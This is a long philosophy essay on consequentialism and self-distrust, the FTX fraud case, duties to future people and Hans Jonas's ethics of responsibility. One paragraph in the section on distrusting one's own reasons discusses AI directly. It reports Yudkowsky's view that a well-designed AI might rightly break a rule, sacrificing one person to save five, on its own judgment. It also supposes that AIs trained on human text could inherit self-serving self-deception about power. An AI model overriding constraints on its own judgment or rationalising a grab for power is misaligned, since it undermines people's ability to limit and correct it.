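The British philosopher R.M. Hare worked out a well-known version in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel who foresees every consequence, has no selfish bias and thinks instantly, so he can pick the best act without rules. At the other extreme is someone who cannot calculate at all and has to rely on principles learned in childhood. Real people are somewhere in between. Most of the time they should think at what Hare called the intuitive level, where they follow simple principles such as "don't lie" and feel guilty if they break one. When they have time and good information, or when two principles conflict, they can move to the critical level, where they choose principles by asking what would happen if people internalized them.

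Hare could therefore agree that the surgeon must not kill one patient to save five. An archangel might do it, but a surgeon who considered it would sometimes misjudge the case, and patients would stay away from hospitals. The best training makes the idea unthinkable, so decent people will recoil from it even in an invented case where it would do good. Hare takes that reaction as a sign that the training has worked, not as evidence against consequentialism.

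Some benefits of a firm rule also depend on other people knowing that it is firm. A bank that reserved the right to spend deposits on anything it judged more worthwhile would soon lose its depositors, even if its judgement were good.

### Reasons to distrust one's own reasons

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, adds that some mistakes are systematic. Revolutionaries often believe they are morally better than the rulers they overthrow, and then become just as corrupt. He thinks they don't plan this, but inherit the tendency from ancestors who had more children because they sincerely believed they were seizing power for everyone's good and then used it for themselves. If he is right, the thought "everyone would be better off if I were in charge" will occur to people whether or not it is true, so it is weak evidence that they should take charge. He therefore recommends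 a rule that sounds paradoxical: anyone who cares about the group should refuse to cheat their way into power, even when the group seems certain to gain.

The evolutionary story is a conjecture, but the rule depends only on the more familiar observation that people are biased in their own favour. Status can mislead them, as power can. *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that people often admire someone for trying to help before seeing all the results, so an altruist can gain status from a plan that later does harm.

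Yudkowsky doesn't think the rule holds for every kind of mind. Creatures who overestimated the harm their self-serving acts did to others would need the opposite rule. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also exempts a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates, and would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five. He argues that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation and would not appear in such an AI by itself. This argument is less reassuring for systems that learn from human writing, because they could pick up human self-deception from it.

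Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, warned that maximising anything is dangerous unless you are sure it is the right thing to maximise. A determined maximiser will first give up whatever the measure leaves out, such as honesty or loyalty. Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, aims to maximise something its members disagree about and cannot define or measure. Karnofsky, a major funder of the movement, thought it had mostly avoided trouble because its members were sensible and moderate, and that its ideas gave them too little guidance. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes that MacAskill defines effective altruism in terms of maximising, and that many members back away from that definition.

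### Do higher stakes defeat self-distrust?

Suppose that people who are convinced a breach of the rules will save 1,000 lives are right one time in 100. The other 99 times they save nobody, and the breach costs 50 lives. The average result is

(0.01 × 1,000) − (0.99 × 50) = 10 − 49.5 = −39.5 lives.

If only one in 100 people who feel convinced they should break a rule is right, and each mistake loses 50 lives, then breaking the rule does more harm than good on average when the prize is below 4,950 lives. Someone who knows these figures should then keep the rule even while she feels convinced, because the other 99 felt the same. But if the prize is a million lives, breaking the rule saves about 9,950 lives on average. If the prize is the survival of all 8 billion people, keeping the rule is better on average only if convinced people are right less than about once in 160 million times, and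 nobody could have evidence of a failure rate that extreme.

The argument therefore weakens as the stakes rise, unless people make more mistakes or the mistakes do more damage.

| Lives at stake | How often the convinced are right | Lives lost when wrong | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 | −39.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 | +9,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | +50 |
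| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | −40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 | −39,500 |

There is some reason to expect more mistakes when the stakes are higher. Real chances to save a million people by breaking a rule are much rarer than chances to save a thousand, but they are no harder to imagine. Frightened people in a hurry also check their reasoning less. However, to offset the higher stakes, accuracy has to fall by roughly the same factor as the stakes rise, so a hundredfold fall isn't enough to offset a thousandfold rise. Very high stakes can also attract more scrutiny, which might make mistakes less common.

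The error rate probably depends more on what the agent stands to gain. Daniel Ellsberg risked prison when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, so self-interest gave him little reason to exaggerate the benefits. A founder has a strong reason to exaggerate them if his plan to save the world would also put him in charge of it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against seizing power than against breaking a rule at one's own expense.

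The damage is likely to grow too, since people with larger aims tend to commit larger breaches. It matters especially whether a failed attempt to prevent extinction makes extinction more likely. Suppose a successful breach would cut the risk by one percentage point and a failed one would raise it by 0.02 of a point. With the same odds of being right, the average change is

(0.01 × −1) + (0.99 × 0.02) = +0.0098 of a percentage point.

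The breach raises the risk on average, however many future people one counts, because success and failure would both affect them. At these odds, this holds as long as a failure would do at least about a hundredth as much damage to humanity's prospects as a success would do good.

It seems plausible that a careful consequentialist would refuse to fake data about a dangerous pathogen, since exposure would discredit everyone else who warns about pathogens. It is much less plausible that they would refuse to commit a small theft that nobody will ever connect with the cause. Consequentialists who accept limits because they distrust their own judgment therefore have a weaker case against secret breaches than against public ones. People who plan a secret breach also tend to be too sure it will stay secret.

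### The FTX case

Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist who said he wanted to get rich so that he could give the money away. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 after he secretly moved billions of dollars in customers' money to Alameda, a trading firm he also controlled. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2026) described him as the driving force behind the fraud and found that he had used some of the money for his own benefit. According to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

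A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026), and the appeals court upheld the conviction in June. In September, Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court to overturn both the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). The government had until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026). He has also asked President Trump for a pardon.

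In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it and keep playing, with a caveat about whether the new world would really add as much value. After ten rounds the expected value would have risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything was left would be about 1 in 840. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing failed. If her account is accurate, he had considered indirect consequentialism and rejected it.

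Leaders of effective altruism condemned the fraud quickly. MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried as a student to earn money to give away, wrote on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. He pointed to passages in his own book, and in Toby Ord's, against doing harm for a good cause. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had posted a similar condemnation the day before and linked to Yudkowsky's essay, in which Yudkowsky says he doesn't steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. Karnofsky later said he would keep most of his own essay but make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring.

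These warnings existed before the collapse, so critics cannot fairly say that the movement approved of such conduct. But Bankman-Fried could have read them, and they did not stop him.

Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX always had enough assets to repay everyone. Some of its investments did very well, especially a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and the newsletter writer Molly White notes that they helped substantially to fund repayment. *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic*, in Dagens PS, reports that most customers had recovered all or nearly all of their claims by March 2026. But the administrators valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrencies.

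The appeals court held that repayment made no difference. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes its ruling that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he might return it. The ruling resembles a side constraint, but a consequentialist who judges acts by their foreseeable results can also refuse to count the Anthropic shares in his favor. He exposed other people's savings to a risk they had not accepted, and a lucky investment doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

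The case cannot show that consequentialism leads to fraud. Bernard Madoff ran an even larger fraud without any such theory, and thousands of effective altruists who reason about expected value have stolen nothing. As with heroic responsibility, only a comparison with people in similar positions could show whether consequentialism makes fraud more likely.

The evidence about Bankman-Fried's motives is also mixed. Ellison's testimony suggests the theory removed an obstacle, though she was cooperating with prosecutors and had reason to stress his part. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper soon after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk about ethics was largely a front. Yet BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Comeback?* reports that he wants to earn money to give away again after prison. Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew his actions were wrong but had made "a very bad bet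 about the likelihood of getting caught", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

The FTX case does support Yudkowsky's more modest claim. A man who said he wanted to serve everyone gained great power, broke the rules and benefited personally, and he still thinks events have vindicated him. The case also shows that breaking the rules can harm the cause it was meant to serve, since FTX's charitable fund could not honour many of its grants, including some for reducing existential risk.

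### Can anyone live by this view?

J.J.C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. If a rule matters only because it is useful, there seems to be no reason to keep it when it is useless. The self-distrust calculation is a partial answer, because it covers all the cases in which people *believe* the rule is useless, and they may be wrong in nearly all of them. But the answer fails when someone can reliably identify a real exception. If independent experts with nothing to gain have checked a plan and agree that a lie would save a city, a consequentialist should want someone to tell that lie. A strict believer in constraints may still oppose it, so the two will not always accept the same limits.

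They also give different explanations when they agree. The consequentialist says the surgeon should not take the sixth patient's organs because surgeons who make exceptions do harm overall. The patient would probably say that his organs belong to him. Hare replies that people thinking at the intuitive level should sincerely hold the patient's view.

Bernard Williams doubted that a consequentialist could hold such limits firmly. He argued that a person who sincerely thinks fraud is out of the question cannot also regard that conviction as a useful device without weakening it. If honesty would ruin her company, she will remember that she valued it only as a device. This is a serious practical problem, because she will be most tempted to recalculate the consequences of fraud when she is least fit to do so.

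People do sometimes manage something similar, though. A recovering gambler may know that one small bet would probably do no harm and still never place it, because he knows that one bet tends to lead to more. He can follow the rule while remembering the reason for it. Banning himself from casinos helps, because keeping the rule then doesn't depend on his resolve. A founder can likewise give the customers' money to an independent custodian.

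Another objection is that the view is elitist. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that people should keep this opinion itself fairly quiet. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suits a ruling class that calculates consequences while everyone else obeys simple rules.

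Hare's version doesn't divide people this way, since everyone thinks at both levels at different times. Self-distrust gives a reason to reject the division, because people with the most power to gain deserve the least trust when they make exceptions to the rules. A consequentialist who accepts this has reason to put the tightest rules on the governors and to publish those rules, so that others can tell when a governor breaks one.

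Derek Parfit pointed out that a moral theory can be true even if people would do better not to think about it. If believing in consequentialism reliably made people commit fraud, a consequentialist would have reason to wish that fewer people believed it, but the theory could still be true. But anyone who defends the theory this way can no longer recommend it to the foundation's staff as a guide to action.

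## Do we owe it to future people to prevent extinction?

People who reject consequentialism believe in limits on what they may do, but also in duties to act, such as keeping promises, paying debts and rescuing strangers when doing so takes little sacrifice. They generally deny that anyone has a duty to produce the best outcome. If no one has that duty, the foundation's staff need another reason to think they must prevent extinction, and it would help to know whom they would wrong by doing nothing.

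Greaves and colleagues think people must work for the long-run future because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh disagrees. In *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2026), she denies that we have such a duty, as she had in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. On her view, we still have a duty not to harm, because causing harm seems worse than failing to produce a benefit.

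Suppose one company buries chemical waste that will poison a town's water in 200 years, while another declines to pay for research that would make the same town rich. Both companies leave the town worse off than it could have been, but only the first does anything to the people who live there. On a view like Unruh's, the first company has a strong duty to stop, while the second is permitted to keep its money.

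For extinction, the distinction is between dangers that people create and dangers they fail to remove. A laboratory that makes a pathogen able to kill everyone raises the risk to eight billion people, all of whom have grounds to complain. A government that doesn't search for asteroids fails to help with a danger nobody created, and most people think duties to help have limits. By Ord's estimate, nearly all of this century's existential risk comes from human activity, so a strict duty not to endanger others would cover most of the danger. But that duty would fall on those who build the weapons and the pathogens, and a foundation that builds neither could meet it without spending anything.

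### Who would have a complaint?

The company that buries the waste, like the pilot who holds up traffic, changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. After 200 years, probably none of the town's residents would have existed if the company had put the waste elsewhere. If their lives are worth living, they can't say that the decision left them worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

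Mogensen uses the problem to argue that a future can be best without anyone having a duty to bring it about. In his main example, Hiroko is deciding whether to have a child. In Southan's version, she will be equally content whatever she does. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child if the only alternative is no child, and to have no child if the only alternative is a gloriously happy one. If all three options are open, it is hard to see why having the mildly happy child should become impermissible. The gloriously happy child would have been a different person, so Hiroko's choice makes nobody worse off.

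In Mogensen's version, Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now, but she could have a different, sighted child by waiting a year. Many people think she must wait. Assuming that blindness lowers a person's welfare, Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better, but he doubts that she is obliged to wait.

Mogensen admits that comparing the options in pairs proves nothing by itself. You may break a lunch date to risk your life saving a stranger, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. This is because saving a stranger at great risk is a strong enough reason to excuse a broken promise, but you aren't obliged to do it. Mogensen finds no similarly good explanation of why Hiroko must wait. He suggests that the happiness of a possible person, like a rescue at great risk, can justify an act but never require it.

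A longtermist could answer that much more is at stake in the future of humanity than in one pregnancy. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko may choose the less happy child once, she may do so repeatedly, until the difference in value is as large as you like. This step is doubtful, because a rich man may turn down any one appeal for help but still act wrongly if he turns down every appeal for fifty years.

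Mogensen mainly discusses efforts to make future people happier, but Hiroko's option of having no child is more relevant to extinction. If she wrongs nobody by remaining childless, a whole generation that did the same would not wrong the people it failed to create, even though humanity would end. The happiness those people might have had could still justify great sacrifices to keep humanity going. According to Southan, it might even justify neglecting some duties to people now alive. Anyone who decides not to work for the future must still fulfil those duties.

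Miserable lives are different, because most people think a couple must not conceive a child who would only suffer. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen thinks it reasonable to expect astronomically many future people whose lives are worse than nothing, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Someone who accepted a duty to avoid such lives but saw no reason to create happy ones would have to welcome extinction. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by letting the happy lives justify the risk of the miserable ones. But that weighs one person's suffering against another's happiness, which those who agree with Nozick that people are separate may not accept.

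### Small claims from a great many people

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, grants for the sake of argument that future people have claims on the living, but still finds those claims too weak. She doubts that many small complaints can add up to outweigh a serious one, since nobody experiences the total. Those who would rescue Jones from the electric shocks, however many viewers missed the match, share this doubt.

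Imagine a programme that lowers each future person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 10⁻⁸. The same money could lower one living patient's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the programme saves

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000,000 lives

in expectation, a billion times more than treating the patient. But the patient's claim is 100,000 times as strong as any other individual's. If claims don't add up, the patient should get the money.

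Many philosophers who share Curran's doubts allow some adding up of claims. It seems right, for example, to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. These philosophers think smaller claims can be added together against a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. Curran tests relevance by asking whether you may refuse to bear the smaller harm yourself to spare someone else the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a very small chance that a car will hit him if he crosses. He must cross, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one. Driving a mile in the United States carries a risk of death of roughly 10⁻⁸.

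One reply is that tiny risks, spread over enough people, result in actual deaths. Curran accepts this when the risks are independent. In her main example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would die if he treated them instead. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million or none of them. Arthur can be almost certain that nobody would die as a result of his treating the patients, so he can't justify funding the research to them in this way.

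How large the danger is to begin with makes little difference to Curran's argument, because a claim depends on how much the money reduces the danger. She makes an exception for measures that are very likely to work, such as leaving money in trust.

Someone might try to defend future people's claims by first deciding which harms are relevant to each other, so that a death is relevant to a death, and only then discounting for probability. Curran thinks this would make ordinary life impossible. An airline could not shorten its flights by crossing an island with one inhabitant, because saving passengers time is not relevant to a death, however unlikely a plane is to fall on him.

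Defenders of adding up harms across people have better examples than this, such as Mogensen's mass vaccination. It is a strong objection to anyone who looks only at each person's risk in advance, but a weaker one to Curran's argument about Arthur, since a doctor can be confident that some people will die without the vaccine. Her argument has more trouble with rare disasters. Suppose a country the size of India has 10,000 old dams, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting and drowning 100,000 people, and repairing one dam costs as much as curing one dying patient. If the government compares the patient with each person below a dam individually, it will choose the patient every time. It will cure 10,000 patients and should expect one dam to burst, killing 100,000 people.

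If the government treated all the repairs as a single decision, it would expect people to die without them and could justify the repairs to the patients. But it is strange that 90,000 lives should depend on whether ministers consider the dams separately or together.

Curran acknowledges that her argument would also seem to rule out many present efforts against natural disasters. She says this may be a reason to give up the doubts about adding together different people's claims. She finds it plausible both that many small inconveniences can't outweigh a life and that it is permissible to work to prevent catastrophes, but she suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow for both.

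### The people already here

There is a case for preventing extinction that leaves future people out altogether. If a catastrophe would otherwise come soon, cutting its probability by one percentage point spares

8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million

expected deaths among people now alive. The non-identity problem doesn't arise, because these people already exist. Nor does the case depend on adding up small claims, since each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 100, ten times what the patient stood to gain. The case is weaker for a catastrophe late in the century, when many of them would have died anyway.

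Few programmes could do that much. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent well on AI work would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. At that minimum, each living person gains a hundredth of what the patient would gain, so Curran's doubts apply again. The money would save 80,000 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each. A donor who wanted to save as many living people as possible would do better with bednets, at $4,000 a life, unless the true effect was more than three times the minimum. A rich country's government has more reason to pay, because American regulators commonly accept safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved.

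Contractualists reach a similar view for different reasons. They hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and they count only objections that individuals can make on their own behalf. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent people from being born, end civilisation, bring pain or early death to the living, and distress those who saw it coming. She accepts only the last two. A plague that killed everybody would therefore be a terrible wrong, but extinction might wrong nobody if it came painlessly after everyone had freely decided not to have children.

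Others say that letting humanity go extinct would betray past generations, who made sacrifices so that it could continue. Finneron-Burns answers that making those sacrifices more worthwhile would be good, but that it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to do so.

Samuel Scheffler thinks the living have more at stake in their successors than Finneron-Burns's list suggests. In one of his thought experiments, you live out a normal life but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In another, everybody becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler conjectures that many activities would come to seem pointless in either case. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that may take decades to develop needs there to be future patients. A novelist or a political reformer might also lose heart, even if the book or reform wasn't meant for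 people in any particular year.

If Scheffler is right, even a painless extinction would take something from people now alive, unless they had all chosen it and didn't mind. Curran classes such reasons as prudential and leaves them outside her argument. They are reasons to want successors for some generations, but perhaps not for a million years. A cancer researcher doesn't lose heart when she reads that the sun will eventually destroy the Earth. Scheffler's conjecture is also about how people would feel, and some would surely keep writing novels even if they knew extinction was coming.

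### Rights before birth

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, goes further and argues that distant people have rights against the living now. He calls them "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. In his main case, a generation could use its resources against the worst effects of climate change two thousand years ahead, but spends them on trivial benefits for itself. Even if a later generation solves the problem and the distant people come to no harm, Floris thinks the first generation wronged them, because it ignored their claims when it decided.

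He compares this with respecting the wishes of the dead, who don't exist now either. He responds to the non-identity problem by following the philosopher Rahul Kumar and saying that the living can owe something to whoever comes to exist, whichever individuals they turn out to be.

Floris thinks expected persons have weaker rights than the living, since they matter only because of the actual persons they may become. A future person's serious interest can still outweigh a living person's trivial one. But if the money for climate policy would otherwise feed hungry people today, and the interests are equally serious, the living come first. He therefore rejects strong longtermism but accepts that the far future is a key moral priority.

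Wilkinson starts from the opposite premise, that a person's date of birth doesn't affect how important it is to help them, if helping is equally easy and predictable. Floris could reply that he doesn't hold a late date of birth against anyone, since someone born in 2960 will have full status in 2960. But any harm would also reach her in 2960. If a man hides a bomb under a school, it is hard to believe that setting the timer for a hundred years makes his act less wrong, apart from the chance that the school will have closed by then.

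Floris's argument also fits climate change better than extinction. A right to a habitable planet protects people who will exist. A duty to prevent extinction for future people's sake would require a right to come into existence, which Floris doesn't argue for. Such a right would be odd, because a couple who changed their minds about a planned child would seem to violate it.

### Where duty and longtermism part

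On these theories the strictest duty is to avoid creating the danger, so they support strong controls on engineered pathogens and on weapons that could kill everyone. They also give governments good reason to pay for disease surveillance and other protection for the living, much as they pay for flood defences. Private donors have more freedom to choose other causes. Work to make people in the year 3000 happier is admirable but optional, unless it prevents lives of misery or stops the living from violating rights of the kind Floris describes. (Someone who agreed with Hans Jonas that humanity must continue to exist would demand more.)

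In *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, Bramble (2023) thinks longtermism is a radical view because it looks so far ahead. He observes that it can sound like a platitude, since any reasonable person wants urgent action on threats such as nuclear war and stray asteroids. The difference between longtermism and this ordinary concern matters when two protective measures compete for the same money.

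Suppose there are two possible measures. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity, and the first measure would cut that risk by one percentage point. The second is a refuge for 10,000 people, chosen by lottery, who would survive and rebuild if a catastrophe killed everyone else. Suppose also that the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 per cent, and that the future population will be 10¹⁴ if humanity survives.

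| | Pandemic measure | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Living people saved, in expectation | 8 million | 100 |
| Fall in each living person's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 80 million |
| Future lives secured, if humanity would recover fully from the pandemic | almost none | 1 trillion |

Someone who considers only living people would choose the pandemic measure, while a longtermist would probably build the refuge. The longtermist's preference depends partly on assuming that the population would recover after a pandemic. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in a *Summary thread* on *Essays on Longtermism*, point out that population models don't guarantee this recovery. If humanity stayed a tenth smaller forever, the pandemic measure would secure 100 billion future lives, and the refuge would be only ten times better.

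The cooling programme is a harder case, because the farmers are among the living people it might save. It is expected to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.09 of a percentage point, which lowers everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 1,100 if the catastrophe would come in their lifetimes. If a billion people share the danger from the altered rains, each faces an added risk of only 1 in 100,000 and is safer on balance. But if only a million farmers share it, each faces an added risk of 1 in 100, and any of them could reasonably reject the plan.

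## Does precaution tell us to act or to hold back?

On Finneron-Burns's contractualist view, humanity might not wrong anyone by freely choosing to die out. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought such a choice would still be deeply wrong. He believed people have a duty to keep humanity in existence, and that this duty doesn't depend on any unborn person's right to be conceived. He also distrusted plans to perfect humanity, so his views don't fully support either side in the dispute over large interventions.

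### The reach of modern technology

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that older moral rules suited people whose actions did not reach far. "Love thy neighbour" concerns people alive at the same time. Farming and fishing seemed to do nature no lasting damage, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for what his acts led to generations later. But modern technology affects the whole biosphere and people not yet born. Its effects accumulate and often can't be reversed, so each generation acts in conditions no earlier one faced, and experience is a poor guide.

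People therefore have a duty to find out what their technology will do. Jonas thinks they can never fully meet it, because their power to act has outgrown their power to predict. He treats this ignorance as a reason for restraint, whereas a consequentialist might assume that the unforeseeable effects cancel out.

He words his new rule in four ways. The first requires the effects of your action to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The others forbid destroying the possibility of such life, forbid compromising the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely, and require people to include humanity's future wholeness among the objects of their will. The rule is mainly for governments, since few private acts have effects on that scale, though it would presumably also apply to a foundation that can cool the planet.

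Jonas didn't think the rule followed from Kant's, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. A person can will, without contradiction, that present people should be happy and that none should come after them. The rule isn't utilitarian either, since Jonas held that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. He also reconsidered the saying "do justice though the world perish", which he thought made sense when the "world" was a city that people could rebuild within a nature that would outlast it.

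In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas took the parent as his model of responsibility. A newborn child can give nothing back and has made no agreement, yet its parents must look after it, and their responsibility covers its whole life and future. Future generations can't repay the living either. The model is less helpful on extinction, because the parents' child already exists. Jonas therefore also needs to claim that responsible beings must make sure there will be others like them.

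### Against extinction and against utopia

Jonas's rule protects "genuine" human life, so survival alone doesn't satisfy it. In 1972 he worried about drugs that would make schoolchildren want to learn and electrodes that would calm aggressive people. He thought that society takes away some of a person's dignity whenever it uses a mechanism in place of persuasion. Choosing a new genetic design for humanity would require wisdom that nobody has. Popper objected to utopian plans because planners couldn't learn from them. Jonas feared that technology was bringing about changes to humanity on the same scale, whether or not anybody had planned them.

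Jonas summed up his position in the book by saying that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole on the outcome of an action (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). This ban rules out the bet on the Earth that Bankman-Fried was willing to take, and would still do so if the bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning a galaxy.

Jonas forbade risking either humanity's existence or what he regarded as its essence, but the two parts of this ban can conflict. Persson and Savulescu want to change human motivation by biological means because they fear that people will otherwise destroy themselves. If nothing else would prevent this, Jonas would have to either risk humanity's essence by allowing the change or risk its existence by refusing it.

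The ban is also hard to apply to the cooling programme. The staff would risk humanity's existence by running it, since it might backfire, but that existence is already at risk if they do nothing. Jonas allowed a leader to risk everything to prevent the worst, though never merely to gain something better. The programme could qualify for that exception, and the staff would then again have to ask whether it would work.

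### Learning from fear

People often know what they dread before they know what they want. Jonas built a method on this observation and called it the heuristics of fear. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are healthy and contented, but drugs and conditioning have replaced most of their choices. A reader who recoils from that world learns something about how much he values choosing his own life. The imagined future doesn't have to be likely, because its purpose is to show people what they value.

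For Jonas, fear also has a role in judging forecasts. When humanity's existence is at stake and predictions are poor, he gives the bad forecast priority over the good one. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Jonas applied this rule only to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, not to fearful fantasies. For those possibilities, the bad forecast takes priority even if the good one is equally well supported.

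Rendall defends the rule as a sensible bet, which people can make without believing that the disaster will happen. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of your house burning down at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think there is a 60 per cent chance that the first is right and a 40 per cent chance that the second is. Insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. On the first adviser's figure it is worth only $50 a year, so you should save your money. But your overall estimate of the risk is

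(0.6 × 0.0001) + (0.4 × 0.001) = 0.00046,

which makes the insurance worth $230. You should buy it, even though the adviser you find more believable is against it.

This example justifies giving the bad forecast more influence, but not absolute priority, because the insurance would be a waste at $300 a year. Rendall argues for a flat ban on apocalyptic gambles on the grounds that people do better by following a firm rule than by calculating afresh each time. Hare made the same kind of argument for ordinary honesty.

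Jonas thought it unfair to mock people who raise an alarm when the disaster doesn't come, since they may have prevented it. Sometimes they did, but people who raised a false alarm can offer the same defense, so it doesn't show which warnings were worth heeding.

### Can anyone have a duty to be afraid?

Most people feel little fear for strangers in the distant future. Jonas thought they had a duty to summon that fear, because they wouldn't act without some feeling. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, asks what kind of duty this could be. We can judge fear by whether it fits the facts, as when a parent tells a child not to fear monsters under the bed. We can also judge it by whether it helps. A diver in trouble has good reason to be afraid, but panic won't help her reach the surface. And we can judge fear, or the lack of it, by what it reveals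 about someone's character. Jonas had all of these standards in mind, but he went further and told people to produce the fear in themselves.

The obvious objection to a duty to be afraid is that people can't feel fear at will, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Ferguson answers with Aristotle's account, in which fear depends on imagining a coming evil, and imagination is partly under our control. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can remember it as she approaches, and drive more carefully. People can likewise try to picture what later generations might suffer. This seems right, but it turns the duty to be afraid into a duty to imagine, which a person could fulfil without feeling any fear.

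Ferguson also doubts that fear would achieve everything Jonas hoped. Fear can lead to despair or denial as easily as to action, and Jonas never said whether children should feel it too. He may also have underrated calm argument. A foundation's trustees could vote to pay for disease surveillance after reading a good report, without feeling afraid.

### Drawing a duty from nature

In 1972 Jonas admitted that he was stuck when it came to proving his imperative, since modern science had undermined the old foundations of ethics. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains that, in his view, scientific materialism had weakened confidence both in God and in the independence of reason. His book tries to supply a new foundation without relying on religion. Dinneen describes an argument that goes roughly like this:

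1. A living thing has to keep taking in matter to stay alive. Unlike a stone, it has something to lose.
2. Purposes therefore existed in nature long before human beings did.
3. Having purposes is good in itself, and infinitely better than having none.
4. Human beings are the only creatures who can take responsibility for other living things.
5. Their first duty is therefore to preserve beings capable of responsibility.

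Many philosophers would reject the third step. They accept that living things strive to survive, but deny that anyone can derive an "ought" from that fact. Jonas replied that their denial assumes nature is free of value, an idea they have borrowed from natural science. He may be right about the assumption, but this doesn't show that nature does contain value. The parasite that causes malaria also has purposes in his sense, and few people would regret its extinction.

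Dinneen points to an endnote where Jonas conceded that the third step exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. Dinneen thinks Jonas did this deliberately, to address readers who already share the preference. If so, the argument may persuade them, but it isn't a proof. Rendall's insurance reasoning also supports a similar ban, and it requires only that people care about the survival of humanity or the welfare of future people.

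### Who would enforce the imperative?

Representative governments answer to people alive now, and Jonas worried that the unborn have no lobby. In the book he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might manage an ecological crisis better than a liberal democracy. He also considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as Plato had allowed. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside accuses him of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism.

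Dinneen replies that Jonas did examine actual communist states. He reads Jonas's passages about tyranny as another use of fear, warning that if people don't limit their consumption voluntarily now, somebody may force them to later. Jonas also hoped the public might respond to the grim truth, so that nobody would need to lie.

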